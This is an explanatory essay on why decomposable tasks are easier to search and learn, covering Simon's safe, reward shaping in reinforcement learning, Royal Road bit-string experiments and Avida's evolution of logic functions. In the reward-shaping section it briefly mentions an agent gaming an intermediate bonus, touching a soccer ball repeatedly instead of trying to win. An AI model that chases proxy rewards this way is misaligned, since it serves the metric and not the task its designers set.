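# How the decomposability of a task affects the difficulty of search and learning

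## What it means for a task to break into steps

A task is decomposable if it can be solved as a series of subgoals, each much easier to reach than the whole. A subgoal is a state or partial result that lies on the way to a solution and can be pursued on its own, such as a lemma in a proof or the key to a later door. The opposite extreme is an all-or-nothing task, which gives the same feedback for every attempt short of full success. A decomposable task and an all-or-nothing task can have the same number of parts and the same number of possible answers, yet the all-or-nothing task can take vastly more effort to solve.

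Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the difference with a safe. Its lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and the door opens only when all ten are right. There are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, so a burglar who never repeats one will try about half of them, or 5 × 10^19, on average before finding the right one. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial then takes about fifty tries on average, and the whole lock about five hundred.

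The figures are correct. The exact averages are (10^20 + 1)/2 trials for the silent safe and 10 × 50.5 = 505 for the clicking one. Finding the same combination at one setting a second would take an average of about 1.6 trillion years on the silent safe and a little over eight minutes on the clicking one.

The same arithmetic works for any task with N steps in which each try at a step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If only the whole counts, an attempt succeeds with probability p^N, and since the average wait for an event of probability q is 1/q attempts, the expected cost is (1/p)^N. If the learner recognises each finished step and keeps it, it waits 1/p tries for each of N steps, and the expected cost is N/p. With p = 1/10 and N = 6 that is a million against sixty. A seventh step adds nine million to the first figure and ten to the second. (For Simon's safe the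 formulas give 10^20 and 1,000, twice his numbers, because they describe a burglar who forgets which settings have already failed.)

Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. If a signal comes only after every k steps, the search takes (N/k) × (1/p)^k tries. With p = 1/10, a six-step task takes 2,000 tries if a signal comes after every third step, and 300 if one comes after every second step. The number of tries depends mostly on the longest stretch without a signal, and much less on the total number of steps.

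### Search, learning from examples, reinforcement learning

The burglar is searching, which means trying candidates and keeping the better ones. In hill climbing, a very simple kind of search, a program makes a small change to its current candidate and keeps the change if the score does not fall. In learning from examples, a program instead receives inputs with the right answers and gradually adjusts its internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors.

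In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards without being given the right answers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon.

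All of these methods depend on differences in feedback. A plateau is a region of attempts, or a stretch of training, in which the feedback does not change and so gives no direction. The silent safe is one large plateau, with the correct combination as the only exception. Its counterpart in reinforcement learning is the sparse reward, which is zero for nearly every action and positive only at rare events, often only at the end. If one action in ten is right at each of six decisions, and the reward comes only after six right actions, an agent that acts at random will collect it on average once in a million episodes and will have nothing to learn from until it does.

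### Four questions about a task

The word "decomposable" runs together four things that can come apart:

- Do subgoals exist?
- Does the feedback show when the learner has reached one?
- Can the learner keep it while pursuing the next?
- Do the learner's own moves, and what it knew beforehand, make each step likely?

For the clicking safe, the answer is always yes, which makes it a good illustration but can also make it misleading.

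Imagine that a locksmith replaces the ten dials with one very long dial bearing 10^20 marks. There are exactly as many settings as before, but no part of a setting to get right, and so no subgoals. The silent safe with ten dials does have them. A burglar with seven dials right is three dials from the end, and simply has no way of knowing it. (Simon's paper also contains the phrase "nearly decomposable", with a technical meaning of its own. It describes systems whose parts interact weakly with each other and strongly within themselves, like a building where heat spreads quickly inside each room and slowly between rooms. That is a property of how a system behaves over time. It says nothing directly about how hard a goal is to find.)

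Whether a subgoal is visible depends on the feedback, which experimenters can change while keeping everything else the same. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares two kinds of feedback on a path-finding task, in which a model must produce a route through a network, node by node, to a target. Under outcome reward, the model receives 1 if it reaches the target by an entirely valid route, and 0 otherwise. Under process reward, it receives 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for every step between two unlinked nodes. If a route reaches the target but contains one illegal jump, outcome reward gives it 0, the same as a route that is wrong throughout, whereas process reward penalizes the model at the jump. However, process reward doesn't show whether a legal step brings the model closer to the target, because it penalizes only illegal steps.

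Designers can also signal partial progress themselves by adding intermediate rewards, which the agent receives before the task is complete. But the agent may pursue these bonuses and neglect the task. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Murphy also reports a 1999 theorem that identifies a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and give the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it moves from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which it discounts later rewards. When γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the bonuses along a path add up to the final potential minus the initial one. Going back and forth therefore earns no net bonus. The total reward changes only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

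For the silent safe, the potential could be the number of dials at their correct setting. The agent would gain 1 whenever it moved a dial to its correct setting and lose 1 whenever it moved one away, so the bonus would serve the same purpose as the click. But only someone who already knows the combination can give that bonus. Although the theorem guarantees that a bonus of this form does not distort the goal, it does not show how to find a useful potential.

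### Keeping what one has reached

Seeing progress helps far less if the learner cannot keep it. Suppose a player needs six zeros from a ten-sided die, which is again the case of p = 1/10 and N = 6. If the player rolls six times out of sight and learns only whether all six were zeros, success takes a million rounds on average, or six million rolls. If the player sees every roll but must start over after any miss, the average is still 1,111,110 rolls. If the player can set each zero aside, the average is sixty rolls. Seeing the rolls reduces the average by a factor of about five, and keeping the zeros reduces it by a further factor of more than eighteen thousand.

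Simon makes the same point with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about a thousand parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in groups of ten, so an interruption destroys only a little work. Assuming a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch, which is somewhat too high. If we count every part placed, including those in the subassemblies Hora completes without interruption, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of roughly two thousand. Simon concluded that the time evolution needs to produce a complex form depends critically on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms.

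Progress on a task can be kept in the world or in the learner. It is kept in the world when a dial stays where the burglar left it. It is kept in the learner when the burglar remembers or writes down each number as it clicks. He then loses little if the owner spins all the dials every night, because he can reset them in a few seconds. Similarly, a reinforcement learner keeps a subgoal when its policy changes so that it reaches the subgoal more reliably in the next episode. Notes would not help the dice player, because knowing that a zero is needed does not make rolling one more likely.

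Sometimes the moves available in a task undo earlier work. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) describes a family of puzzles called Suitcase Lock, with N dials of M digits each and 2N actions. Half of the actions each turn a fixed set of dials forward by one digit, and the other half turn the same sets back. The experimenter can choose how many dials an action turns on average. When the average is one, the puzzle is Simon's lock without the clicks. When it is N − 1, each action turns almost every dial, so even if the dials clicked, a burglar who had set the third dial correctly would move it out of place with nearly any further action.

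Yet the puzzle's construction guarantees that every setting can be reached from every other, so for each dial, some sequence of actions turns that dial and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the turns add up, the sequence has the same effect from any starting setting. An agent that carries out each of these sequences as a single decision, called a macro-action, can set the dials separately, as if they were not linked. Finding the sequences may still be hard.

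### The learner's moves and its prior

In that example, the burglar's available moves changed while the lock stayed the same. People who study search often picture the candidates as a landscape, in which height is the score and neighbouring points are one move apart. Jones (1995) argued more generally for a "one-operator, one-landscape" view, in which each operator (a rule that turns one candidate into another) defines its own landscape. A program that uses several operators moves on several landscapes, and a plateau or dead end under one operator may be a slope under another. On this view, whether a problem is smooth or rugged depends on which moves are available.

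The learner also has a prior, which is whatever makes some attempts more likely than others before it trains on the task. Simon names previous experience as one of two sources of selectivity in problem solving, along with information about how the paths tried so far have turned out. He also warns that the safe example may exaggerate the savings, since it assumes that every combination is equally probable. A burglar who knows that the owner picks every number from the same ten favourites faces 10^10 combinations instead of 10^20. That is still too many to try by hand, but it is fewer by a factor of ten billion, without any feedback from the safe.

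In reinforcement learning, the prior can determine whether learning begins. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle world, so they knew the exact prior and the right answer. They then applied reinforcement learning to groups of attempts, rewarding only the outcome. When the right action was rare at the start, each run either learned it everywhere or never learned it. The expected number of groups in which the action succeeds, known before training, predicted whether a run would learn it. An expected number of about 35 gave even odds.

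Suppose a learner makes independent attempts in groups of sixteen. If the right action succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about one group in 63 contains a success, so getting 35 such groups takes about 2,200 groups in all. If it succeeds once in a hundred thousand, getting 35 takes nearly 220,000. The threshold of 35 is probably not universal, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that it changed with the learning rate and with the size of the model, which ranged from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. The number of groups containing a success still predicted the outcome across these changes. This finding also qualifies the formulas above, which hold p fixed. A learner's p is supposed to rise with training, but under this kind of reward it starts to rise only after enough successes have occurred through luck or the learner's prior.

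The difficulty of a task therefore depends on its feedback and its learner as well as the task itself, and length alone predicts rather little. Opening a safe with the same combination can take anywhere from five hundred tries to fifty billion billion, depending on the feedback from the lock and who is trying to open it. The remedy also depends on why the task is hard. Intermediate rewards are the obvious remedy to try when subgoals exist and the learner cannot see them, but they would do little for the dice player who must start again after each miss. A macro-action may help where later moves keep undoing earlier ones, and better preparation may help where the learner almost never tries the right thing. Strings of zeros and ones are the simplest place to test any of this, because an experimenter can change only the credit for a partly right answer while keeping the string and the searcher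 the same.

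## Bit strings with and without credit for partial solutions

A program searches for a hidden string of n zeros and ones by submitting any string it likes and seeing its score. The hidden string is all ones by convention, which doesn't help the program as long as it treats zeros and ones alike. Theorists measure the program's work by the number of strings scored, or evaluations, because they assume that scoring takes most of the time (Lehre, 2026, *Agentic Algorithm Design*).

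The standard program is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one offspring. It starts from a random string. At each step it copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy independently with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as high as the original. On average one bit flips, but any number can, so the algorithm can in principle get from any string to any other in one step. The four standard test functions differ only in how they score a string.

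### Four scoring rules

OneMax scores a string by its number of ones, so every correct bit earns credit. When i bits are still wrong, the chance that a step corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about i/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. This is the product of i/n, for flipping a wrong bit, and about 1/e, for leaving all the other bits unchanged. The next improvement therefore takes about en/i evaluations. Adding up these waits gives en(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which grows like en ln n. Much of that time is spent on the last few bits, because the algorithm picks bits at random and most are already right. *Fitness Probability Distribution of Bit-Flip Mutation* (2013) reports that Witt proved the same en ln n time, up to a term proportional to n, for every function that adds up a separate weight for each bit, even if the weights differ.

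LeadingOnes counts the ones from the left and stops at the first zero, so 11101111 scores only 3. To improve the score, the algorithm must flip one particular bit, the first zero, and leave all the ones before it intact, which takes between n and en evaluations on average. The bits further right have never affected the score, so each is a one with probability 1/2. About half of them are therefore already ones when the algorithm reaches them, and it needs only about n/2 improvements. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) gives the total as about 0.86n² evaluations.

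Jump rewards each added one, as OneMax does, until the string is k bits short of the target. After that, adding ones lowers the score until the complete string earns the maximum. An algorithm at the edge of this gap must flip exactly the k wrong bits in one step. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the probability of this as (1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k), so the expected wait is between n^k and en^k evaluations. Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by roughly n. An algorithm that flips only one bit at a time can never cross a gap of two or more, because it rejects the first step.

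Needle gives the same score to every string except the target, so the search is a random walk. Doerr and Kelley's formula gives about 1.58 × 2^n evaluations for large n, which is worse than the 2^n that random guessing takes. The algorithm wastes about 37% of its evaluations on copies with no flipped bits, which matches the extra factor of 1/(1 − 1/e).

With 64 bits, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs approximately:

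| Function | What earns credit | Expected evaluations | With n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Every correct bit | en ln n | 600 |
| LeadingOnes | Correct bits in order | 0.86n² | 3,500 |
| Jump, k = 3 | Every correct bit, up to a gap of three | n³ to en³ | 685,000 |
| Needle | The full string only | 1.58 × 2^n | 2.9 × 10^19 |

(The OneMax figure is below en ln n, which is 724, partly because a random string starts half right.)

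### The Royal Road experiment

Real problems rarely give credit for each correct bit or for none. In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed functions between these extremes, called Royal Roads, to test an explanation of how genetic algorithms work. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings and lets those with higher scores leave more offspring. It uses mutation and crossover, which joins part of one parent to part of another. The explanation, Holland's building-block hypothesis, is that the algorithm finds short pieces that score well, and crossover then combines them into larger and better ones.

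The function R1 divides a string of 64 bits into eight adjacent blocks of eight. Each block adds 8 points if all its bits are ones and nothing otherwise, even if seven of them are ones. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest expected the genetic algorithm to do well on R1 and simple hill climbing to do badly, because a hill climber would have to get many bits right before each increase in score.

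They compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers that change one bit at a time:

- **Steepest-ascent hill climbing** tries all 64 single flips and makes the one that raises the score most. If none raises it, the program starts again from a new random string.
- **Next-ascent hill climbing** works through the bits from left to right and keeps each flip that raises the score. It also restarts when it finds none.
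- **Random-mutation hill climbing** flips a random bit and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. It never restarts.

The genetic algorithm had a population of 128. Mitchell gives its other settings in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*: crossover for 70% of pairs, a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit, and a cap of 1.5 on the expected offspring of any string, to stop one good string from taking over the population too fast. Each program ran 200 times.

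| Program | Mean evaluations (standard error) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 (186) | 5,775 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 (2,304) | 54,208 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | over 256,000 | over 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | over 256,000 | over 256,000 |

One of the three hill climbers solved the function ten times faster than the genetic algorithm it was designed for, but the other two never solved it.

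### Drifting across a plateau

Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* attributes the gap between the hill climbers to a small difference in their rules. Only random-mutation hill climbing accepts a string that scores the same as the current one.

A program that accepts only improvements can finish a block only if at least seven of its eight bits start as ones. Nine of the 256 possible settings of a block qualify. All eight blocks must qualify, which happens in about one random string in 430 billion. The limit of 256,000 evaluations allowed steepest ascent roughly 4,000 starts.

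The program that accepts equal scores can instead wander. If a block has five ones, a flip leaves it with six or four, and the program keeps either result because both score zero. This movement, which biologists call neutral drift, is not directed toward the target. A block with seven ones is more likely to move away than to finish, because seven of the eight possible flips turn a one into a zero. But a block has only 256 settings, so the program soon reaches the right one if it keeps flipping bits.

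The average time can be calculated exactly. When Doerr and Kelley's method is adapted to single flips, the expected number of flips for one block of K bits is

(K/2) × [C(K,1)/1 + C(K,2)/2 + ... + C(K,K)/K],

where C(K,j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of K. For K = 8 the bracket comes to 75.3, and four times that is 301.2. This is a bit more than 256 because a random walk often returns to settings it has already visited.

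Mitchell and colleagues use the same figure to predict the time for the whole string. The first complete block takes 301.2 evaluations. (All eight blocks are drifting, each at an eighth of the speed, and the first of them finishes after about as long as one block would need at full speed.) From then on the program rejects every flip inside the finished block, since it would lose 8 points. One evaluation in eight is wasted, and the second block takes 8/7 as long as the first. The third takes 8/6 as long, and the last takes 8 times as long, because seven flips in eight now land in finished blocks. The total is

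301.2 × (8/8 + 8/7 + 8/6 + ... + 8/1) = 301.2 × 21.74 ≈ 6,549.

The measured average of 6,179 is about two standard errors lower, which is reasonable agreement for a prediction with no adjustable numbers.

If the 64 bits formed a single block, the same program would need slightly more than 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, evaluations. The target and the moves are the same, and the program still accepts equal scores. Splitting the credit into eight parts makes the search nearly 3 × 10^15 times shorter. By the same formula, four blocks of 16 bits take about 590,000 evaluations, and two blocks of 32 take about 13 billion.

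For the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, Doerr and Kelley report that the time on a Royal Road with blocks of d bits is proportional to 2^d × (n/d) × log(n/d + 1). Doubling the number of blocks a little more than doubles the cost, whereas adding one bit to every block comes close to doubling it. They also study a version in which the blocks must be completed from left to right, as in LeadingOnes. By choosing how the block length grows with n, they can make the expected time grow at any rate faster than n² and slower than an exponential in n. (Theorists of neural networks have a related measure called the leap, which concerns how many new inputs a network must pick up at once.)

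The formula assumes that all unfinished blocks score the same. If they lose points instead, the search can no longer drift and has to jump. Doerr and Kelley mention a function called Plateau, which is like Jump except that all strings in the gap score the same as those at its edge. The number of evaluations it takes is roughly the number of strings on the plateau multiplied by the number of steps until one flips between 1 and k bits. For 64 bits and k = 3, that is about 70,000 evaluations, compared with 685,000 for Jump, because the search can move across the plateau.

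### Why the genetic algorithm was slower

R1 has subgoals, and its score rises whenever a string completes one. The genetic algorithm's trouble was keeping them.

In a typical run that Mitchell describes, the initial population happened to include two copies each of the second, fourth and eighth blocks, and none of the other five. Strings with these blocks scored well and multiplied quickly. But the strings that carried the second and fourth blocks also had zeros in the positions of the third, and their offspring inherited those zeros along with the useful blocks. The third block appeared early in the run and spread a little, but the descendants of the other strings crowded it out. The same thing happened when it appeared again.

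Mitchell and colleagues call this hitchhiking, after a similar effect in biological populations. Crossover should separate good blocks from the bad bits next to them, but the algorithm cut each pair of parents at only one point, which rarely fell exactly between two adjacent blocks. The 128 strings in the population were therefore not 128 independent attempts at the third block. The hill climber had only one string, but it never lost a block it had completed.

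Giving more credit for partial solutions can slow a genetic algorithm down. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) first used a function that rewarded completed blocks, pairs of blocks, halves and the full string. The algorithm took 590 generations on average over 50 runs with crossover, and 1,022 without it. They then removed the rewards for pairs and halves, expecting the search to slow down, but it took only 427 generations. Those rewards had marked real progress towards the target, but they were too large. Because the algorithm makes more copies of high-scoring strings, the descendants of a string with a completed pair took over within a few generations, and the population lost blocks it had already found in other strings.

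### The idealised algorithm and R4

Mitchell and colleagues defined an idealised genetic algorithm to find out how fast one could be without hitchhiking. It draws a new random string at every step. When a string contains a block not found before, the algorithm instantly and permanently copies that block into a saved string. Each block has a 1/256 chance of appearing in each draw, so the expected time to collect all eight is about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8), or 696 evaluations. A simulation of 200 runs also averaged 696.

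This is about nine times faster than the hill climber, mostly because each new string tests all eight blocks, whereas a single flip tests only one. The algorithm is useless in practice because it must be given the blocks in advance. Its time is a lower bound, and the real genetic algorithm took 88 times as long.

The function R4 was meant to bring the real algorithm closer to the ideal. It has 128 bits in sixteen blocks, and four levels: single blocks, pairs, groups of four, and groups of eight. A string starts with 1 point and gains only 0.2 for each level it reaches, so no string gets far enough ahead for its copies to take over the population. Mitchell and colleagues also used a larger population, of 500, and cut the parents at several points during crossover. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing took similar times to reach the first level. The genetic algorithm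 reached the second and third levels much faster, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

The result supports the hitchhiking explanation but does not isolate it, because R4 also makes the task harder for the hill climber. A string with five unpaired blocks scores the same as a string with one, so the hill climber can now lose a completed block without lowering its score. A population can hold different blocks in different strings until crossover combines them.

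*Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) returned to 64 bits and made the task harder for hill climbers by adding small penalties next to finished blocks. For example, once the first block is complete, a one in the ninth position lowers the score by 0.1 points, and so does a one in the tenth, although the second block needs both. Random-mutation hill climbing rejected these losses and never finished in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations. The genetic algorithm finished 48 of its 50 runs, in about 65,000 evaluations on average. Belding then allowed the hill climber to accept any loss of up to 0.1 points. It finished all 50 runs, in 6,244 evaluations on average, which is about what the original hill climber had needed on R1. The tolerance worked so well because Belding knew the size of the penalties, and a completed block was worth at least ten times as much.

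### When crossover can use the blocks

Crossover can still help on Jump, because it can fill in all the missing ones at once, which mutation almost never does. Suppose two strings are each missing k ones, in different places. They differ in 2k positions, and at each of these one parent has the correct bit. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so it gets all 2k right with probability 1/4^k. With k = 3 that is one chance in 64, however long the string is.

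For crossover to help, the parents must be missing different bits, but selection tends to fill a population with near-copies. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, analysed a genetic algorithm that favours the two most different strings as parents. They proved that, with a suitable population size, its expected time on Jump is at most proportional to k × 4^k × n log n. Mutation alone needs about n^k. The best bound they cite for a genetic algorithm that uses crossover regularly, but has no such preference or other means of preserving diversity, is around n^(k−1), only a factor of n better than mutation alone.

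On easier functions, crossover can help even with a population of two. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, proved that crossover at least halves the time on OneMax for a broad class of genetic algorithms with moderate population sizes. Sometimes a mutation corrects one bit and spoils another, leaving the score unchanged. A hill climber must choose between the two versions, while a genetic algorithm can keep both and later combine their correct bits. Sudholt found a similar advantage in experiments with a population of two on a Royal Road of 200 blocks with five bits each. The algorithm favored keeping non-duplicate strings, which protected the variety that Mitchell's population had lost.

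Two algorithms that receive the same scores can differ exponentially in running time. Lehre had language models design search algorithms and prove bounds on their running times in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For a class of problems called CycleUncover, the models produced an algorithm whose expected running time is at most on the order of n², while the standard (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs exponential time. The scores therefore contain enough information for a fast search, but the standard algorithm cannot use it.

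## Digital organisms that evolved a complex logic function

Every block on the Royal Road was part of the answer, so a search could complete the blocks in any order but had to complete them all. In programming, a subgoal can help without being required, because many different programs compute the same function, and a program that computes a simple function may contain code that a harder one can use. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let programs evolve to see how much a hard function depends on simpler ones.

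The Avida software holds a population of up to 3,600 self-copying programs, called digital organisms, on a grid. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The organism runs its genome, copies it one instruction at a time, and divides. The offspring takes over a neighbouring cell or the parent's own, killing any organism already there, so organisms that copy themselves faster tend to spread. During copying, each instruction has a 0.25% chance of mutating into another, and each genome has a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one.

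Every population began as identical copies of one ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. The ancestor could not compute any logic function, but an organism could earn extra processing time by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of one of nine functions. The only logical instruction was nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so organisms had to build all the other functions from it. Each reward multiplied the organism's speed by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that can compute the function.

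| Functions | nand operations needed | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism earns each reward only once in its life, but the rewards multiply. An organism that performs all nine functions increases its speed by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million.

EQU, short for "equals", outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It needs more nand operations than any other function of one or two inputs, as well as instructions that move the intermediate results around. The shortest program for it that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand has 19 instructions and cannot copy itself. An organism is rewarded for a function only if all 32 output bits are correct, so each function is a small all-or-nothing task, much like a block on the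 Royal Road. Even the easiest function requires more than one mutation from the ancestor.

### Taking the simpler rewards away

Lenski and colleagues ran the experiment with three kinds of reward scheme. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, by the ancestor's generation time.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
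| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 schemes with ten populations each. Eight schemes removed the reward for one simpler function, and 28 removed the rewards for a pair. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no single function or pair was necessary. Removing one or two rewards may have caused the drop from 46% to 34%, but chance could also explain it (p = 0.076).

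EQU never evolved in the 50 populations where it was the only function rewarded. These populations tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. Fifty failures are compatible with a success probability of up to about 6% per run, but EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

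Removing the rewards for any one or two simpler functions had little effect, but EQU never evolved when all eight rewards were removed. Much of the reason is probably that the functions share code. In a lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. If one function stops earning a reward, the others still preserve much of the same code. The 23 successful populations reached EQU with different sets of simpler functions. The immediate parents of the first EQU performers could do between four and eight of them, with a median of seven, and each function was missing from at least one parent. The experiment does not show how few rewards would have been enough, because it did not test leaving out between three and seven functions.

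Later runs by Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, help to explain the failures. They ran Avida 20 times without rewarding anything. Until the first EQU performer appears, a population that can earn a reward only for EQU is in exactly this position. On average, 6.4 of the nine functions arose at least once per run through mutation alone, although XOR and EQU never did. The functions that did arise stayed rare. NOT was the commonest, and on average even it peaked at under 3% of the population. NOR arose in 12 of the runs, but typically in only a couple of organisms at a time. Random mutation could find most of the subgoals, but without a reward the population did not keep them long enough to build on them. (Nelson and Sanford used a longer ancestor and a higher mutation rate, so the numbers would not be the same in the original experiment.)

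### A lineage of 111 steps

Avida can record every ancestor, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the successful lineage in one population from the first organism to EQU. They counted a step whenever an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Because these steps come from a lineage that succeeded, their proportions do not represent mutations in general, most of which are neutral or harmful in Avida.

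Thirteen of the 45 helpful steps produced a function that the parent lacked, and six of those replaced a simpler function with a more complex one. The neutral steps are the same kind of drift that carried the hill climber across the plateaus of the Royal Road. Most of the harmful steps, fifteen in all, lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have hitchhiked with a useful mutation that followed soon after.

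Two of the harmful steps, including step 110, cut fitness by more than half. Step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever carried the resulting genome. One of them produced the offspring that first performed EQU. To test whether this was a coincidence, Lenski and colleagues reversed only the step 110 mutation in that offspring and found that it could no longer perform EQU.

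Losing the reward for NAND at step 110 halved the organism's speed. The next mutation multiplied the speed by 32 for EQU but also destroyed AND, which divided it by 4, so the two steps together raised it fourfold. A hill climber that rejects every loss would have refused step 110 and could have reached EQU from there only by making both changes at once. The loss of NAND happened without foresight of the later gain, whereas people who solve a Rubik's Cube disturb finished parts on purpose.

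The score therefore did not rise steadily as this lineage evolved EQU, but this does not show that complex functions normally require a large drop in score. The mutation just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 successful populations, and reversing it eliminated EQU in three of those five.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why Avida produces pairs of mutations that are beneficial together even though the first is harmful alone. Suppose the first mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction s. Its carriers last about 1/s generations, during which the second mutation may arise at rate μ₂. Useful pairs then accumulate at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s, compared with μ₁ for a mutation that is useful by itself. In Avida, the chance that a given instruction changes into a particular other instruction is about 1 in 10,000 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness,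 a specific pair should appear about once in 50 million births. A run has roughly 57 million births, so a population that has the right genome to start from should produce such a pair about once. If copying errors were ten times rarer, useful single mutations would be ten times rarer and useful pairs a hundred times rarer. For this reason, Barton and Zuidema considered the pattern unlikely in most real organisms, though they mention biological examples.

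Later experiments measured how much the harmful steps matter over a longer time. In *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, Arthur Covert (2010) describes having Avida test each new mutant before it entered the population. When a mutation was harmful, the program either restored the parent's genome or drew another mutation. Populations without harmful mutations ended with significantly lower fitness under both methods. The second method keeps the mutation rate the same, so a shortage of variation alone does not explain the result.

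Only a few of the harmful mutations produced the advantage. In 50 ordinary populations, each evolved for 45,000 generations, Covert and his colleagues found 36 harmful mutations that later became beneficial and opened the way to further gains. Eleven of these were necessary for the population's continued evolution. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) also reports that the advantage shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was raised or lowered substantially, much as Barton and Zuidema's argument would suggest.

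In one case in Covert's dissertation, a harmful mutation removed an obstacle to evolving EQU. The lineage had acquired a faster way of copying itself, which gave it a small advantage but made EQU difficult or even impossible to evolve. The mutation overwrote this improvement. When Covert reran evolution in this case, populations reached EQU by three different paths.

Fitness can thus fall while the chance of eventual success rises. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) measure that chance by restarting a population many times from saved points in its history and counting how often each point leads to a solution. When they applied this method to programs evolving to solve a problem, the chance of success sometimes rose when fitness did not, so tracking fitness alone would have missed some of the progress.

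### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this is what evolutionary theory requires, and pointed out that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions went unrewarded.

Ewert, Dembski and Marks, critics from the intelligent-design movement, call the rewards "stair steps" that supply the search with information. In *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, they report that removing the rewards worsens Avida's performance, and Lenski agrees. They also found that a simple evolutionary strategy reached the target in far fewer instructions than Avida, much as a hill climber beat the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road. Ewert later argued that Avida assumes that realistic cases offer useful intermediate functions.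 A post on The Panda's Thumb, *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), replied that natural environments are full of gradients, and that a test of a theory has to include the variables the theory considers relevant.

The reply is a sound defence of the experiment, whose purpose was to compare what happens with and without rewards for intermediate steps. It does not settle how often nature rewards such steps, which depends on the history of each organ and cannot be learned from Avida. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) quotes Lenski's own summary, which includes this condition. He says random mutation and selection can produce complex features provided that the environment favours "some (but not all) transitional forms". In the same article, the biologist Francisco Ayala was more sceptical, saying that computers can give you only what you put in.

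### How much the rewards have to be worth

Nelson and Sanford objected that the rewards in Avida are too large. The smallest doubles an organism's speed, while beneficial mutations in nature rarely have so large an effect. They gave all nine functions the same reward and varied its size, counting a function as evolved if at least half the population could perform it at the end. With the usual doubling scale, 8.6 functions evolved on average. With a uniform reward of 25%, 5.8 did. With 7.5% or less, none did, and populations that had already evolved the functions lost them. Nelson and Sanford estimated that half the functions evolve at a reward of about 20%.

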